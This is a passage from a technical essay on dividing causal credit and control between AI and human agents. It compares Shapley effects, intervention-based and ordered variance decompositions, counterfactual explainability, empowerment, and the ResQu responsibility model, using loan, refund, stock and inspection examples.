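This is the average fall in remaining variance when an observer who knows the noise of T also learns the noise of j. Averaging over all orders then gives a Shapley effect calculated on noise terms instead of actions. Noise terms are independent even when actions are not, so the averaging splits each interaction equally and no longer mixes it with correlation. Linear models have no interactions, and Janzing and colleagues show that the method then reduces to a simple analysis of variance on the noise terms, like the sums above.

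The equation for the outcome can also contain noise, such as luck in whether a borrower repays. This noise gets a share too, so the listed agents' shares may add up to less than 100%.

Nobody can normally see or set a noise term, which raises the question of why its share should count as causal. The reply is a *structure-preserving intervention*. An ordinary intervention on the human sets H to a fixed value and cuts its link to the AI. In a structure-preserving one, the experimenter keeps the link and takes over only the human's own part:

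1. Observe the AI's action A.
2. Draw a value e′ from the usual distribution of the human's noise.
3. Set the human's action to 0.6A + 0.8e′.

The records look the same as before, but the experimenter now controls e′. Holding e′ fixed would reduce the variance by 20%, from 3.2 to 2.56.

Intrinsic contributions are useful for finding where the variation in outcomes came from, because an agent gets credit only for the variation it adds unpredictably. A clerk who forwards the AI's figures unchanged gets no credit, which seems right. But an officer who always moves the AI's proposal halfway towards 150 also gets no credit, because the rule is fixed. That rule cuts the variance of the loans by three quarters, and intrinsic contributions can't measure this kind of control.

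### Dividing variance by ordinary interventions

One can also ask how much the variance would fall if an intervention fixed the actions of a group S. This gives a value function,

v(S) = Var(Y) − E[Var(Y | do(actions of S))]

where the average is over the values the actions usually take. Suppose that the human follows the AI. Fixing the AI's action leaves only the human's noise, with a variance of 0.64, so it removes 2.56. Fixing the human's action leaves A alone, with a variance of 1, so it removes 2.2. Fixing both removes 3.2. Shapley's formula then averages over the two orders:

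| Action fixed first | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| Human | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| Average | 1.78 | 1.42 |
| Share | 55.6% | 44.4% |

The human gets more than twice the intrinsic share because fixing the human's action also stops the AI's influence from passing through it. Of the 2.2 in variation removed, only 0.64 comes from the human's own noise, and the other 1.56 started with the AI.

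| | Intrinsic contributions | Shapley division by ordinary interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Human follows AI | AI 80%, human 20% | AI 55.6%, human 44.4% |
| AI follows human | AI 20%, human 80% | AI 44.4%, human 55.6% |
| Both follow a briefing | Briefing 75%, AI 12.5%, human 12.5% | Briefing 31.2%, AI 34.4%, human 34.4% |

Both methods solve the bystander problem. At Northbank, neither the officer's noise nor setting the officer's amount changes the loan, so both methods give the officer 0%, compared with a Shapley effect of 40.5%. The same holds for the officer at Eastbank. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (2026), the features do not cause the outcome, and both intrinsic contributions and Shapley values based on interventions likewise give them zero importance.

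At Southbank, where the officer does influence the loans, the methods give different results. The officer's intrinsic contribution is 81% and the AI's is 19%. With ordinary interventions, the officer's share is 40.5% and the AI's is 59.5%. These shares match the plain Shapley effects because fixing the AI's amount fixes the loan, whatever the officer does.

The two methods differ most for an agent that only passes things on. Suppose the AI proposes an amount, a clerk copies it into the contract, and the contract determines the loan. Fixing either the proposal or the clerk's entry removes all the variance in the loan amount, so a division by ordinary interventions gives the AI and the clerk 50% each. The clerk's intrinsic contribution is zero. A lender that wants to know why loan amounts differ should use the intrinsic figures. The equal split is more useful if the lender wants to know where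 it could step in to change the amounts, because changing the clerk's entry would work as well as changing the AI's proposal.

Ordinary interventions also require a choice between measuring the variance an action explains and measuring the variance that fixing it removes. The law of total variance no longer guarantees that these are equal, because setting H independently of A changes the variance of Y. When the human follows the AI, fixing the human's action removes 2.2 of the original variance, but drawing that action at random reduces the total variance to 2, of which the action explains only 1. If we use explained variance under intervention as the value of each agent alone, and keep 3.2 for the pair, the AI's share rises from 55.6% to 74% and the human's falls from 44.4% to 26%. Describing a method only as "based on interventions" therefore does not specify which shares it would produce.

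*On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a related measure, the *do-Shapley value*, which divides the expected outcome instead of the variance. For a given case, a group's value is the average outcome when an intervention sets the group's actions to what they were in that case. Witter and colleagues use the causal graph to speed up the calculation. If every path from one agent to the outcome passes through others whose actions are already fixed, fixing that agent's action as well does not change the distribution of the outcome. In a chain of ten agents, each of which influences only the next, every group gives the same result as its last member alone, so ten calculations cover all 1,023 non-empty groups. The same shortcut works for variances, since the whole distribution is unchanged.

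### Following the causal order

Averaging over every order includes some that run backwards, with the human's noise coming before that of the AI whose proposal the human read. Saarela and Karvanen (2026), in *Graph-based causal variance decompositions*, choose one order instead and treat it as part of the question. Let X₁, …, X_k be the actions and any other causes, in the chosen order. Then

Var(Y) = Σⱼ E[Var(E[Y | X₁, …, Xⱼ] | X₁, …, Xⱼ₋₁)] + E[Var(Y | X₁, …, X_k)]

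Each term in the sum is the variance that Xⱼ explains beyond what the earlier variables do. The last term is the unexplained variance. For the human who follows the AI, the AI's term is 2.56, the human's is 0.64 and the unexplained variance is zero, which matches the intrinsic contributions.

The equation holds in any order, even one that puts effects before causes, so it proves nothing about causes by itself. Saarela and Karvanen show when a term has a causal meaning. If causes come before effects, the variables placed before Xⱼ must form a *valid adjustment set*, meaning that comparing cases in which they are equal removes every source of association between Xⱼ and the outcome except the effect of Xⱼ. Then

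E[Y | Xⱼ, earlier variables] = E[Y | do(Xⱼ), earlier variables]

and the term calculated from records equals the one that interventions would give. When the records include every common cause, the condition holds automatically.

The condition applies to each term separately, so the method is useful even when logs are incomplete. In Saarela and Karvanen's example, a patient's social group influences their clinical condition, both influence which hospital treats them, and all three influence whether treatment is timely. A hidden factor also affects both clinical condition and timeliness. The term for clinical condition has no causal interpretation, because the records mix its effect with that of the hidden factor. The terms for social group and hospital can still be interpreted causally. Similarly, a lender could have a valid figure for its officers but not for its AI.

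A fixed order also credits each interaction to the later agent. Suppose a loan needs approval from both an AI and a human. The AI approves half of all applications. The human sees the AI's decisions first but approves half of the applications whether the AI approved or rejected them. The human then gets two-thirds of the variance, compared with half under Shapley averaging.

Sometimes the graph doesn't determine an order, for example when two agents act without influencing each other. Saha and colleagues average over all the orders that put causes before effects. Saarela and Karvanen prefer to combine such agents into a *cluster* if they play the same kind of role, and give the cluster one share that includes their interactions. In the briefing story, the briefing gets 75% and the two agents together get 25%. Clustering avoids an arbitrary split, but for three reviewers who vote independently,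 it shows only that the panel accounts for 100% of the variance, which the firm already knew.

Shares that follow the causal order are easier to calculate than those from Janzing and colleagues' full averaging. If there are no hidden common causes, conditioning on the noise terms of all the earlier agents leaves the same variance as conditioning on their actions or setting those actions by intervention. Saha and colleagues point out that an analyst can therefore calculate the shares from ordinary records without recovering any noise terms. Full averaging requires more because it also includes what a later agent's noise explains when an earlier agent's action is unknown.

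### Redrawing the noise

Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, extend the total index in the same way that Janzing and colleagues extend the Shapley effect. They take their idea from studies of twins, which compare relatives who share an environment but not all their genes. Imagine a twin for each case, in which one agent's noise is a fresh draw and everyone else's noise is the same. If Y is the outcome of the actual case and Y′ that of its twin, the agent's *counterfactual explainability* is

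Var(Y − Y′) / (2 Var(Y))

When the human follows the AI, redrawing the AI's noise changes the outcome by 1.6 times the difference between the two draws. The variance of this change is 5.12, and dividing it by 6.4 gives the AI a share of 80%. As with total indices, these shares can add up to more than 100%. Gao and Zhao report the interactions as overlaps instead of dividing them.

Their examples show why the causes of a correlation matter. If one online video is an unauthorized copy of another, the original creator should get all the credit for what both achieve. If a television presenter reads out a computer model's weather forecast, the credit for the forecast's accuracy should go to the model. Shapley effects would split the credit equally in both cases.

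Causal structure can matter even when actions are uncorrelated. Consider the clinic that refers a scan to a senior radiologist when the AI and the first human reader disagree. The records show that the two readings are independent and evenly split. Gao and Zhao's measure gives three different answers, depending on how the readings come about:

| How the readings come about | AI | Human | Interaction |
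|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reader sees the other's reading | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The human sees the AI's reading and chooses at random whether to agree | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| The AI sees the human's reading and chooses at random whether to agree | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the human decides whether to agree with the AI, the human alone determines whether a scan goes to the senior radiologist. The AI's reading determines only which reading the human must give to disagree.

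This measure also helps when vendors list components separately. Gao and Zhao prove that an agent nobody else influences keeps the same share when the analyst adds later steps to the graph, provided the expanded graph describes the same system. The AI that the human follows gets 80% whether or not the analysis includes the human's action. If the analyst instead adds detail within an agent, the relevant components together get the agent's original share.

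### What logs leave open

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, note that conclusions about interventions require assumptions beyond those needed to describe associations. For shared control, the main assumption is the causal graph. We cannot tell from logs alone which graph is right, but knowledge of the workflow can rule some out. For example, an officer who has no access to the AI's proposal cannot be following it.

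Hidden common causes are harder to exclude. Suppose both agents follow the briefing, but the log doesn't mention it and the analyst assumes that the human follows the AI. The analyst would then attribute 80% to the AI and 20% to the human, when each actually contributed 12.5%. The AI's term calculated from the log is 2.56, but intervening on the AI's action would give only 1, because the human's action would not change. The human's term, 0.64, does match the result of intervening on the human's action among cases in which the AI took the same action. It still exceeds the human's intrinsic contribution of 0.4, because part of what the human does in those cases comes from the briefing. As Saarela and Karvanen point out, a term can have a sound causal interpretation without being an intrinsic contribution.

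An analyst can use the graph to check in advance whether the log is sufficient. Witter and colleagues prove that it is enough to check interventions on single agents. If the graph and the data determine the average outcome of setting each agent's action alone, they also determine the average outcome of setting the actions of any group together. With ten agents, that means 10 checks instead of 1,023. The checks assume that the graph is correct, so they will not reveal a hidden cause missing from it. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, emphasizes that all causal and counterfactual claims are conditional on assumptions.

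Intervening on a model trained on logs can also mistake correlation for influence. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* gives an example in which X influences M, and M influences Y. A model trained to predict M relies equally on X and Y, because Y is a good clue to M. Setting Y to a new value then changes the model's prediction, although it would not change M itself. Similarly, if a lender trains a model to predict the AI's proposals and includes the officer's later amounts as an input, intervening on those amounts may make it look as if the officer influenced proposals that the AI had already made. To avoid this error, the analyst has to intervene on the process that produced the actions, or on a model with the right causes in each equation.

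Even the correct graph and unlimited data may not determine the shares. Janzing and colleagues show this with an exclusive-or example. The same problem arises with a loan officer who tosses a fair coin after reading the AI's recommendation. In one model, the officer ignores the recommendation, approving on heads and rejecting on tails. In the other, the officer follows the recommendation on heads and does the opposite on tails. In both models, the officer approves half of the applications, whatever the AI recommends.

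Suppose the AI recommends approval half the time. If the officer ignores the recommendation, the AI's intrinsic contribution is 0% and the officer's is 100%. If the officer uses the coin to decide whether to follow it, the recommendation and the coin combine like the two readings in the clinic, and Shapley averaging gives each agent 50%. A log that records the recommendation and the decision but not the coin toss fits both models equally well.

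Gao and Zhao give a similar example where the same graph and data are compatible with shares of 100% and 50% for the same variable. They get a single answer by assuming that if one case would have a higher outcome than another under one recommendation, it would not have a lower outcome under a different recommendation. This rules out the officer who sometimes does the opposite of what the AI recommends. The assumption is plausible if officers differ only in how generous they are, but less so if some distrust the AI on certain applications. Gao and Zhao acknowledge that the assumption isn't justified in practice just because it is convenient.

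Estimation adds further uncertainty. Gao and Zhao applied their measure to the incomes of 36,566 US adults, with race and sex as causes of education and all three as causes of income. Together the three factors explained between 10% and 15% of the variance in log income in most age groups. Education explained the most, from 5.4% to 15.7% depending on the age group, and sex explained from 1.3% to 9.3%. But two other ways of estimating the equations for the same causal graph gave considerably different results.

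The ordered decomposition avoids the ambiguity about the coin. The AI comes first and explains nothing, so it gets 0% in both models and the officer gets 100%. That makes the figure reproducible, but it doesn't show that, in one of the models, reversing the AI's recommendation would reverse every decision.

### When an experiment settles the matter

An experiment can settle whether one agent follows another. Suppose a firm sets the AI's action to +1 in a random half of its test cases and to −1 in the other half. If the human follows the AI as in the first story, the human's average action will differ by 1.2 between the halves. If not, it will differ only by chance. With 50 cases in total, a difference of 1.2 is more than four standard errors, which is enough to distinguish the two possibilities. To find out whether the AI follows the human, the firm has to vary the human's action and observe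 the AI's.

If neither agent responds to the other, the correlation must come from something they share, but the experiment doesn't show how much each agent added. The figures of 75% and 12.5% assume that both depend on the briefing equally. If the AI's action only restated the briefing, the briefing would account for 80%, the human for 20% and the AI for nothing, yet the records and experimental results would be the same. To distinguish these cases, the firm would need to record the briefing or vary it too.

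Ordinary interventions are easier to study. A firm can randomize each agent's action separately, then both together, and measure how much variance remains when it fixes one or both. These measurements are enough to calculate the 55.6% and 44.4% division without assuming a graph or recovering the noise. The results hold for the kinds of cases tested, and only if the test doesn't change how people behave. For example, officers who learn that some proposals are random may stop following any of them.

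Measures based on noise terms can require assumptions even after a perfect experiment. Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability*, study experiments that randomize several factors independently. When those factors do not fully determine the outcome, the experiment alone generally does not identify their counterfactual explainability, so Zhang and Gao assume that the unexplained part of each case's outcome is the same whatever values the factors take. This assumption can be reasonable for a loan amount, but it fails for a yes-or-no decision whenever the factors affect the decision without fully determining it.

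Zhang and Gao also offer a test of whether a factor's share is zero. It repeatedly redraws the random assignments and counts how often chance alone produces a result at least as strong as the real one. The test would probably not detect the officer with the coin, because half of the applications get approved whether the lender's randomly assigned recommendation is to approve or to reject, even if the officer would have decided every one of them differently under the other recommendation.

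Detecting this would require seeing the same case decided twice, with the same coin toss but different recommendations. No experiment can do that with a person, who remembers the first decision and may be in a different mood for the second. Developers can sometimes do it with software by replaying an AI agent's run with the same random numbers and changing only the input. If an AI reviews a human's recommendations, such replays could show how often reversing the recommendation would reverse the AI's decision. If a human reviews an AI's recommendations, the lender can still estimate their average effect, but the human's share of the variance may depend on an assumption that no trial can check.

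## Control that leaves little variance to explain

Every method so far divides the variation in outcomes among the agents, whether that variation is observed or would occur under an intervention. A reviewer who can stop any action but seldom does will account for little of it. An agent that keeps an outcome steady, like the thermostat, leaves little variation to divide. Both cases are reasons not to treat an agent's share of explained variance as its share of control.

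### A veto that is seldom used

Suppose an AI proposes paying a refund in half of all cases. A human approves 99% of the time, independently of the AI, and the refund goes out only if the AI proposes it and the human approves. If a payment counts as 1 and no payment as 0, the outcome's variance is almost exactly 0.25. The human's decision alone explains about 0.0025 of this, and the interaction between the two decisions explains about another 0.0025. The human's first-order index is therefore about 1%, the total index is 2% and the Shapley effect is 1.5%. The AI's Shapley effect is the remaining 98.5%.

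The Shapley effect would be 50% if the human approved half the time and 75% if the human approved 1% of the time. The human's authority is the same in all three cases, since no refund goes out without approval.

The total index can be split to show where the difference comes from. For someone who already knows what the AI did, the human's decision H either settles the outcome Y or makes no difference, so

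T_H = P(the human's decision settles the outcome) × Var(H) / Var(Y)

The human's decision matters whenever the AI makes a proposal, so the probability that it matters is 1/2 in all three cases. But Var(H) is 0.0099 for a human who approves 99% of the time and 0.25 for one who approves half the time. The index combines what the human can decide with how much their decisions vary.

The human's 1.5% share is about right as an explanation of why some cases ended in a refund and others did not, since in 10,000 cases the AI proposes about 5,000 refunds and the human stops about 50. But it is a poor measure of who could have stopped a given refund. Vetoes may also be rare because earlier vetoes changed what the AI proposes. If developers train the AI on past rejections until it no longer proposes what the human would reject, the human's share falls to zero, although the human's standards now shape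 every proposal.

### What an agent could have done

Explained variance takes an agent's alternatives from its usual behaviour. Another approach is to look for the mix of actions that would make the outcome depend on the agent as much as possible. The result is the agent's *empowerment*, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. For an action A and an outcome Y that the agent can observe,

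Empowerment = max I(A; Y)

where I is the mutual information and the maximum is over all probability distributions for A. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses that the measure concerns potential actions, not actual ones. For the human with the veto, who has to decide without seeing what the AI did, the figures are:

| How often the human approves | Mutual information with the outcome | Shapley effect |
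|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 bits | 1.5% |
| 50% | 0.31 bits | 50% |
| 40% | 0.32 bits, the maximum | 56% |

The human's empowerment is 0.32 bits no matter how often the human approves. A human who approves 99% of the time uses about 3% of it.

Treating all available actions as equally likely can understate an agent's control. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picks among them at random, the mutual information between action and result is less than a tenth of a bit, because the one action with a different effect is rarely chosen. Empowerment is a full bit, because the agent can choose between two results.

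When actions are numbers, the analyst also has to limit their size, because unlimited adjustments could carry unlimited information. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) sets such a limit for linear systems with normally distributed noise. For a single action, the standard formula is ½ log₂(1 + s/n), where s is the most variance the action can add to the outcome and n is the variance from everything else. A loan officer who could add a variance of 3 to an outcome that otherwise has a variance of 1 has an empowerment of 1 bit. The officer would account for 75% of the outcome's variance by adding the full 3, but only about 3% by adding 0.03.

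Empowerment measures authority better than explained variance does, but it does not divide control among the agents. In the refund example, the AI's empowerment is 0.96 bits and the human's is 0.32, which add up to more than the one bit a yes-or-no outcome can hold. An agent's empowerment also depends on how the other agents usually behave, though not on its own habits. If the human approved half the time, the AI's empowerment would drop to 0.32 bits.

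It also includes options that nobody wants the agent to use. Janzing and colleagues mention the driver of a bank's money transporter, who could have stolen the money and in that sense has a significant influence on the bank's revenue. They would count theft in an analysis of revenue only if it happened with significant probability. By the same reasoning, an unused veto would not count. The bank wants its reviewers to be able to reject bad loans and does not want its drivers to be able to steal, but neither explained variance nor empowerment reflects this difference.

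The larger problem is that empowerment doesn't depend on the person's goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to reach one. An assistant can block all progress towards the goals but let the person flip any of seven switches that don't affect them. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8³ = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the assistant instead freezes the switches and lets the person pursue the goals, empowerment is only 3.7 bits, but the person can reach any of the four. An assistant built to maximize the person's empowerment would therefore block the goals and let the person flip the switches.

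Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from the outcome. This fails as a measure of control too. If someone rewires a working interface so that each of two goals produces the result meant for the other, the observer learns exactly as much as before, but the person never gets what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write that none of the quantities they compare is "the amount of control the human exerted".

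*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl et al., 2025) likewise argues that more options are not always better. In its example, one player can step on a key that opens a lock for a teammate. If the lock blocks a useful path to the target, opening it gives the teammate another option and makes the teammate surer of what to do. If the lock blocks an irrelevant path, the extra option has no value.

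*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) therefore measures human power by the capability to attain a wide range of possible goals. It relies on a model of how people behave, which can allow for their limited rationality and for what they know about the AI. Under a veto, someone who wants to prevent a refund can always do so, while someone who wants a refund to go out succeeds only when the AI proposes it, which is half the time. These rates, 100% and 50%, describe the veto's authority and stay the same however often the human uses it. This assumes that the human can tell which refunds to stop. A reviewer who approves everything unread has the same formal authority, and to find out whether that reviewer would stop a bad refund, the firm would have to plant some bad proposals among the good ones.

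People also disagree about which capacities amount to control. In *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025) asked 71 participants to choose between virtual rooms for collecting gold coins, before the coins appeared. Some rooms had a few places that a player could certainly reach, and others had more places that a player might reach. A version of empowerment with an adjustable preference between certainty and possibility best explained the choices of 50 participants. About two-thirds of them preferred possibility and a third preferred certainty. Another 17 participants seemed simply to count the available actions.

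### Agents that keep an outcome steady

A veto can matter most when it leaves no variance. Suppose one proposal in 100 would cause a loss of 100, the rest are harmless, and a reviewer stops exactly the harmful ones. The loss is 0 in every case, so there is no variance to explain. Without the reviewer, the variance of the losses would be 99, so the reviewer's steadying effect is a reduction of 99.

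The effect of steadying an outcome can also be divided among agents. Suppose swings in demand would give a shop's stock level a variance of 100 if nobody reacted to them. Alone, an AI that adjusts the orders cuts each deviation to a fifth of its size, and a human buyer cuts it in half. When both act, the buyer halves what the AI leaves, so a tenth of each deviation remains.

| At work | Variance left | Reduction |
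|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 |
| AI alone | 4 | 96 |
| Human alone | 25 | 75 |
| Both | 1 | 99 |

The separate reductions add up to 171, far more than the 99 that the two agents achieve together, because either alone could achieve most of that reduction. Shapley's averaging over orders also works here. The AI adds 96 if it comes first and 24 if it comes second, averaging 60. The human adds 75 if first and 3 if second, averaging 39.

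Measures of explained variance don't capture this control. The remaining deviations are a tenth of the original swings in demand, so the intrinsic contributions are 100% for demand and zero for both agents. In the records, the swings in demand, the AI's adjustments and the buyer's adjustments are exactly proportional to one another, so Shapley effects would give each a third of the remaining variance of 1 and leave out the 99 that the agents removed.

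The division by ordinary interventions from the previous section does reflect the steadying, but as negative shares. If an experimenter fixes the AI's adjustment at a constant value, the AI no longer responds to demand, and the variance rises from 1 to 25. Fixing the buyer's adjustment raises it to 4, and fixing both raises it to 100. The "variance removed" is therefore −24, −3 and −99, and Shapley's formula gives the AI −60 and the buyer −39. These are the steadying credits with the sign reversed. A negative share under this method can therefore mean that an agent was helping to steady the outcome.

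The credits depend on what would replace an absent agent. If the shop would replace its AI with a simple ordering rule that left a variance of 9, the AI alone would improve on the rule by 5, not 96. The same choice arises in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), which measures an AI assistant's effect on a bystander's empowerment by comparing the assistant's policy with a stated reference policy. The shop could get all the figures from an experiment with four conditions (neither agent, each alone, and both), if it can go some weeks with nobody reacting to demand.

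### When two agents do the same job

Now suppose the shop has two AI agents, each of which can cancel the whole disturbance. When stock is 10 units short, each orders 10 without checking the other's order, so the shortage becomes a surplus of 10. Every deviation changes sign but keeps its size, so the variance is back to 100.

Each agent alone reduces the variance by 100. Adding the other raises it back by 100, so each agent averages (100 − 100) / 2 = 0. Two agents that never placed an order would also get 0, but switching off either of these two would immediately fix the shop's problem. Comparing the team with and without one agent shows this, since each agent then gets −100.

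The agents are skilled enough to get a credit of 50 each. They would do so if the second agent could see the first one's order, because it would then order nothing and the variance would be 0. They would also do so if each ordered half of what was missing. A manager who saw only the credits of 0 could not tell whether to replace the agents or let them see each other's orders, so reports should also include the four variances behind the credits.

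### Why good regulators leave no trace

The cyberneticist Ashby explained what an agent needs in order to keep an outcome steady. His *law of requisite variety* holds that an agent who reacts in the same way to two different disturbances will generally get two different outcomes, so it needs as many responses as there are disturbances to counter. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the formula

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

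where V is variety, the logarithm of the number of distinct possibilities, and E, D and R stand for the outcomes, the disturbances and the regulator's responses. K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs, as insulation does in a house. With nine disturbances, three responses and no buffering, there must be at least three different outcomes. Under any one response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome, so a given outcome can occur at most once per response and can cover at most three disturbances.

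Chin and colleagues make requisite variety one of their four conditions for being in control, and include in it how often and how forcefully a system can intervene. A reviewer with a veto has only two responses but can block any number of bad proposals. This is consistent with the law of requisite variety because rejecting any proposal leads to the same outcome, no action. But a reviewer who has to turn eight kinds of faulty proposal into one correct result needs eight different corrections if each fault requires its own.

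The law implies that a good regulator's actions must vary a great deal, even though the outcome hardly varies. One might expect an analyst to find the regulator by looking for a link between the two. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, shows that there may be none. He simulated a controller that tries to hold a variable at zero while a random disturbance pushes it around. The variable is the sum of the controller's action and the disturbance, and the action changes at a rate proportional to the remaining error. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlations were:

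| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Action and outcome | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and outcome | 0.043 |
| Action and disturbance | −0.999 |

The standard deviation of the disturbance was 23.2 times that of the outcome, so the controller removed 99.8% of the variance. Its action directly affects the outcome but is uncorrelated with it. The action is almost perfectly correlated with the disturbance, which the controller never measures directly.

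This happens because the error determines how fast the action changes, not how large it is. Over a long run, a quantity that stays within bounds has no correlation with its own rate of change. Collecting more data does not help. A broader measure such as mutual information also fails if the readings are too far apart in time. Kennaway shows this with the voltage and current of a capacitor, which are mathematically related in the same way. Many methods for inferring causal graphs from data assume that a cause is correlated with its effect unless the graph itself implies otherwise. When applied to a good controller, these methods may leave out the arrow from its action to the outcome.

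This controller's total index is close to 100%, because the action and the disturbance together determine the outcome exactly. Its first-order index is close to 0, and its Shapley effect is about 50%. But this is half of the 0.2% of the variance that remains. A similar controller that left 10% of the variance would have a Shapley effect of 45%, so the Shapley effect barely reflects how well the controller works.

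In a second simulation, Kennaway let the target vary as much as the disturbance did. The outcome then had a correlation of 0.998 with the target and −0.031 with the disturbance. If a human sets the target and an AI regulates the outcome, the human accounts for more than 99% of the variance, and the AI's intrinsic contribution is zero. The human does have control over the outcome, but only because the AI counteracts the disturbance. Without the AI, changing the target would have no effect on the outcome.

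### Steady at the wrong value

Variance also ignores whether the steady value is the one that anybody wants. A thermostat that holds an office at exactly 30°C reduces the variance of the temperature to zero. The remedy is to replace variance with the average squared distance from a target c:

E[(Y − c)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − c)²

The first term on the right is the variance, and the second is the squared gap between the average outcome and the target. An agent now gets credit for bringing the outcome closer to the target, either by reducing its variance or by shifting its average. The loan officer who adds the same sum to every loan has an explained variance of zero, but gets credit for the whole correction if the AI's recommendations are all too low by that sum.

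The change can reverse a ranking. Suppose the shop's stock would be on target on average if nobody reacted, but the AI over-orders and leaves it 6 units too high on average. The buyer again halves whatever deviation remains, including the AI's excess.

| At work | Variance | Squared gap | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| AI alone | 4 | 36 | 40 | 60 |
| Human alone | 25 | 0 | 25 | 75 |
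| Both | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90 |

The AI's Shapley credit falls from 60 to 37.5, and the human's rises from 39 to 52.5. The variances do not change, so an analyst who looked only at the variances would still rank the AI first.

The two terms may also be worth reporting separately. Janzing and colleagues remark that a large average delay on a railway is a flaw in the schedule, while large variation in the delays points to problems in running the trains. Similarly, someone could correct the AI's constant excess in the shop by changing one setting, but reducing the variance further would take a better forecast of demand.

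Squared distance also works when each case has its own target, such as the right loan for each applicant, if someone can specify the target. People may disagree about what the target should be. Suppose an office averages 22°C with a variance of 3 without a thermostat, and 20°C with a variance of 1 with one. The thermostat reduces the average squared distance from 7 to 1 for someone who wants 20°C, but raises it from 3 to 5 for a colleague who wants 22°C, so its credit by the colleague's target is −2.

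## How much a human adds to a decision aid

In many workplaces, a machine classifies a case and a person then decides what to do about it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure of the person's share in these decisions. They use "responsibility" to mean causal contribution, not duty, legal liability or moral blame.

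### The human share as a remainder

Let A stand for everything the machine measured, concluded and recommended, and let Y be the action finally taken. The human share is

E[H(Y | A)] / H(Y)

The human's share is the fraction of the outcome's entropy that remains, on average, for someone who knows all of the machine's variables. It is 0 if those variables determine the outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of them. In the earlier example, the officer who follows an AI's recommendation nine times out of ten has a share of 47%.

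The formula is the total index with entropy in place of variance. The AI in that example gets the other 53%, which is its first-order index in entropy form. The two shares add up to 100% because the model's observer always learns the AI's output first, and the human gets credit only for what is left. The AI therefore gets the credit for whatever the two have in common.

This order makes sense when the human reads the machine's output before deciding, since the machine may have caused the agreement. But suppose a doctor and an AI diagnose patients separately, and only the doctor's diagnosis counts. Half of the patients have the disease, each diagnosis is correct 90% of the time, and the errors are independent. The two agree on 82% of patients, which gives the doctor a share of 68%. The doctor's share falls to 14% if both are correct 99% of the time, and to zero if both are always correct.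 A doctor who diagnosed by tossing a coin would have a share of 100%. The AI has no influence in any of these cases, yet its share rises to 100% as both diagnoses become more accurate.

This figure is unfair to the doctor as a measure of who caused the decisions, because changing the AI's output would not change any diagnosis. It only measures how well someone could have predicted the diagnoses from the AI's output alone. A hospital thinking of replacing the doctor might want to know that, but the figure does not describe how the hospital works now.

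The model also assumes that the human is the only source of noise in the system. In practice, the human share also includes anything else that the machine's variables don't explain, including luck.

### An inspector with a warning light

Predicting the share requires knowing how a sensible person would combine the machine's output with their own judgement. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) uses *signal detection theory*, a standard account of how people and instruments tell a signal from background noise, and applies it to a factory inspector. Defective items are longer on average than intact ones, but the two ranges overlap, so the inspector cannot always identify a defect by length alone. The inspector's *sensitivity* is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. A machine with its own sensitivity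 shows a red light for a suspected defect and a green light otherwise.

Suppose that 40% of items are defective, the inspector's sensitivity is 1 and the machine's is 2.3. The light is then correct for about 87% of defective items and 87% of intact ones. The calculation goes as follows:

1. After a red light, the probability of a defect rises from 40% to 82%. After a green light, it falls to 9%.
2. The inspector changes the length at which to reject an item. After a red light, only an unusually short item passes, and after a green light, only an unusually long one fails.
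3. A correct decision earns one point, rejecting an intact item costs one and accepting a defective item costs two. With these payoffs, the best cutoffs lie 1.95 standard deviations on either side of the midpoint between the two average lengths.
4. An inspector who uses these cutoffs overrules the light on about 1.6% of items. Someone who knows the light is left with 0.115 bits of entropy out of 0.98, so the human share is 12%.

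With variance instead of entropy, the same inspector would get about 6%.

Douer and Meyer repeated the calculation for sensitivities between 0.6 and 3:

| Machine's sensitivity compared with the human's | Human share |
|---|---|
| More than three times as high | Close to 0% |
| More than twice as high | Below 20% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Less than a third as high | Close to 100% |

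These figures assume that 20% of cases contain a signal, that both kinds of measurement follow normal distributions, and that the human and the machine pick up unrelated evidence about each case. They also assume that the human knows how accurate the machine is, responds to it optimally, and judges the severity of each kind of error as the machine's designers do. Douer and Meyer found that the pattern holds for other signal rates and payoffs, as long as the human and the designers agree on them.

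An inspector who is no better than the machine can thus get well over half of the credit. When both perform poorly, the light provides little information, so the inspector relies mostly on the length of the item. The inspector's judgement is often wrong, but the measure counts errors as contributions too.

Disagreement about how serious different errors are can raise the human share even when the machine is much better. Suppose the designers of the warning light want to miss almost no defects, so they set it to turn red for 99.6% of defective items, which means it also turns red for 65% of intact ones. The machine's sensitivity is still 2.3, but about 80% of items now get a red light, and only half of those are defective. The inspector has to work out which ones, so the human share rises from 12% to 73%.

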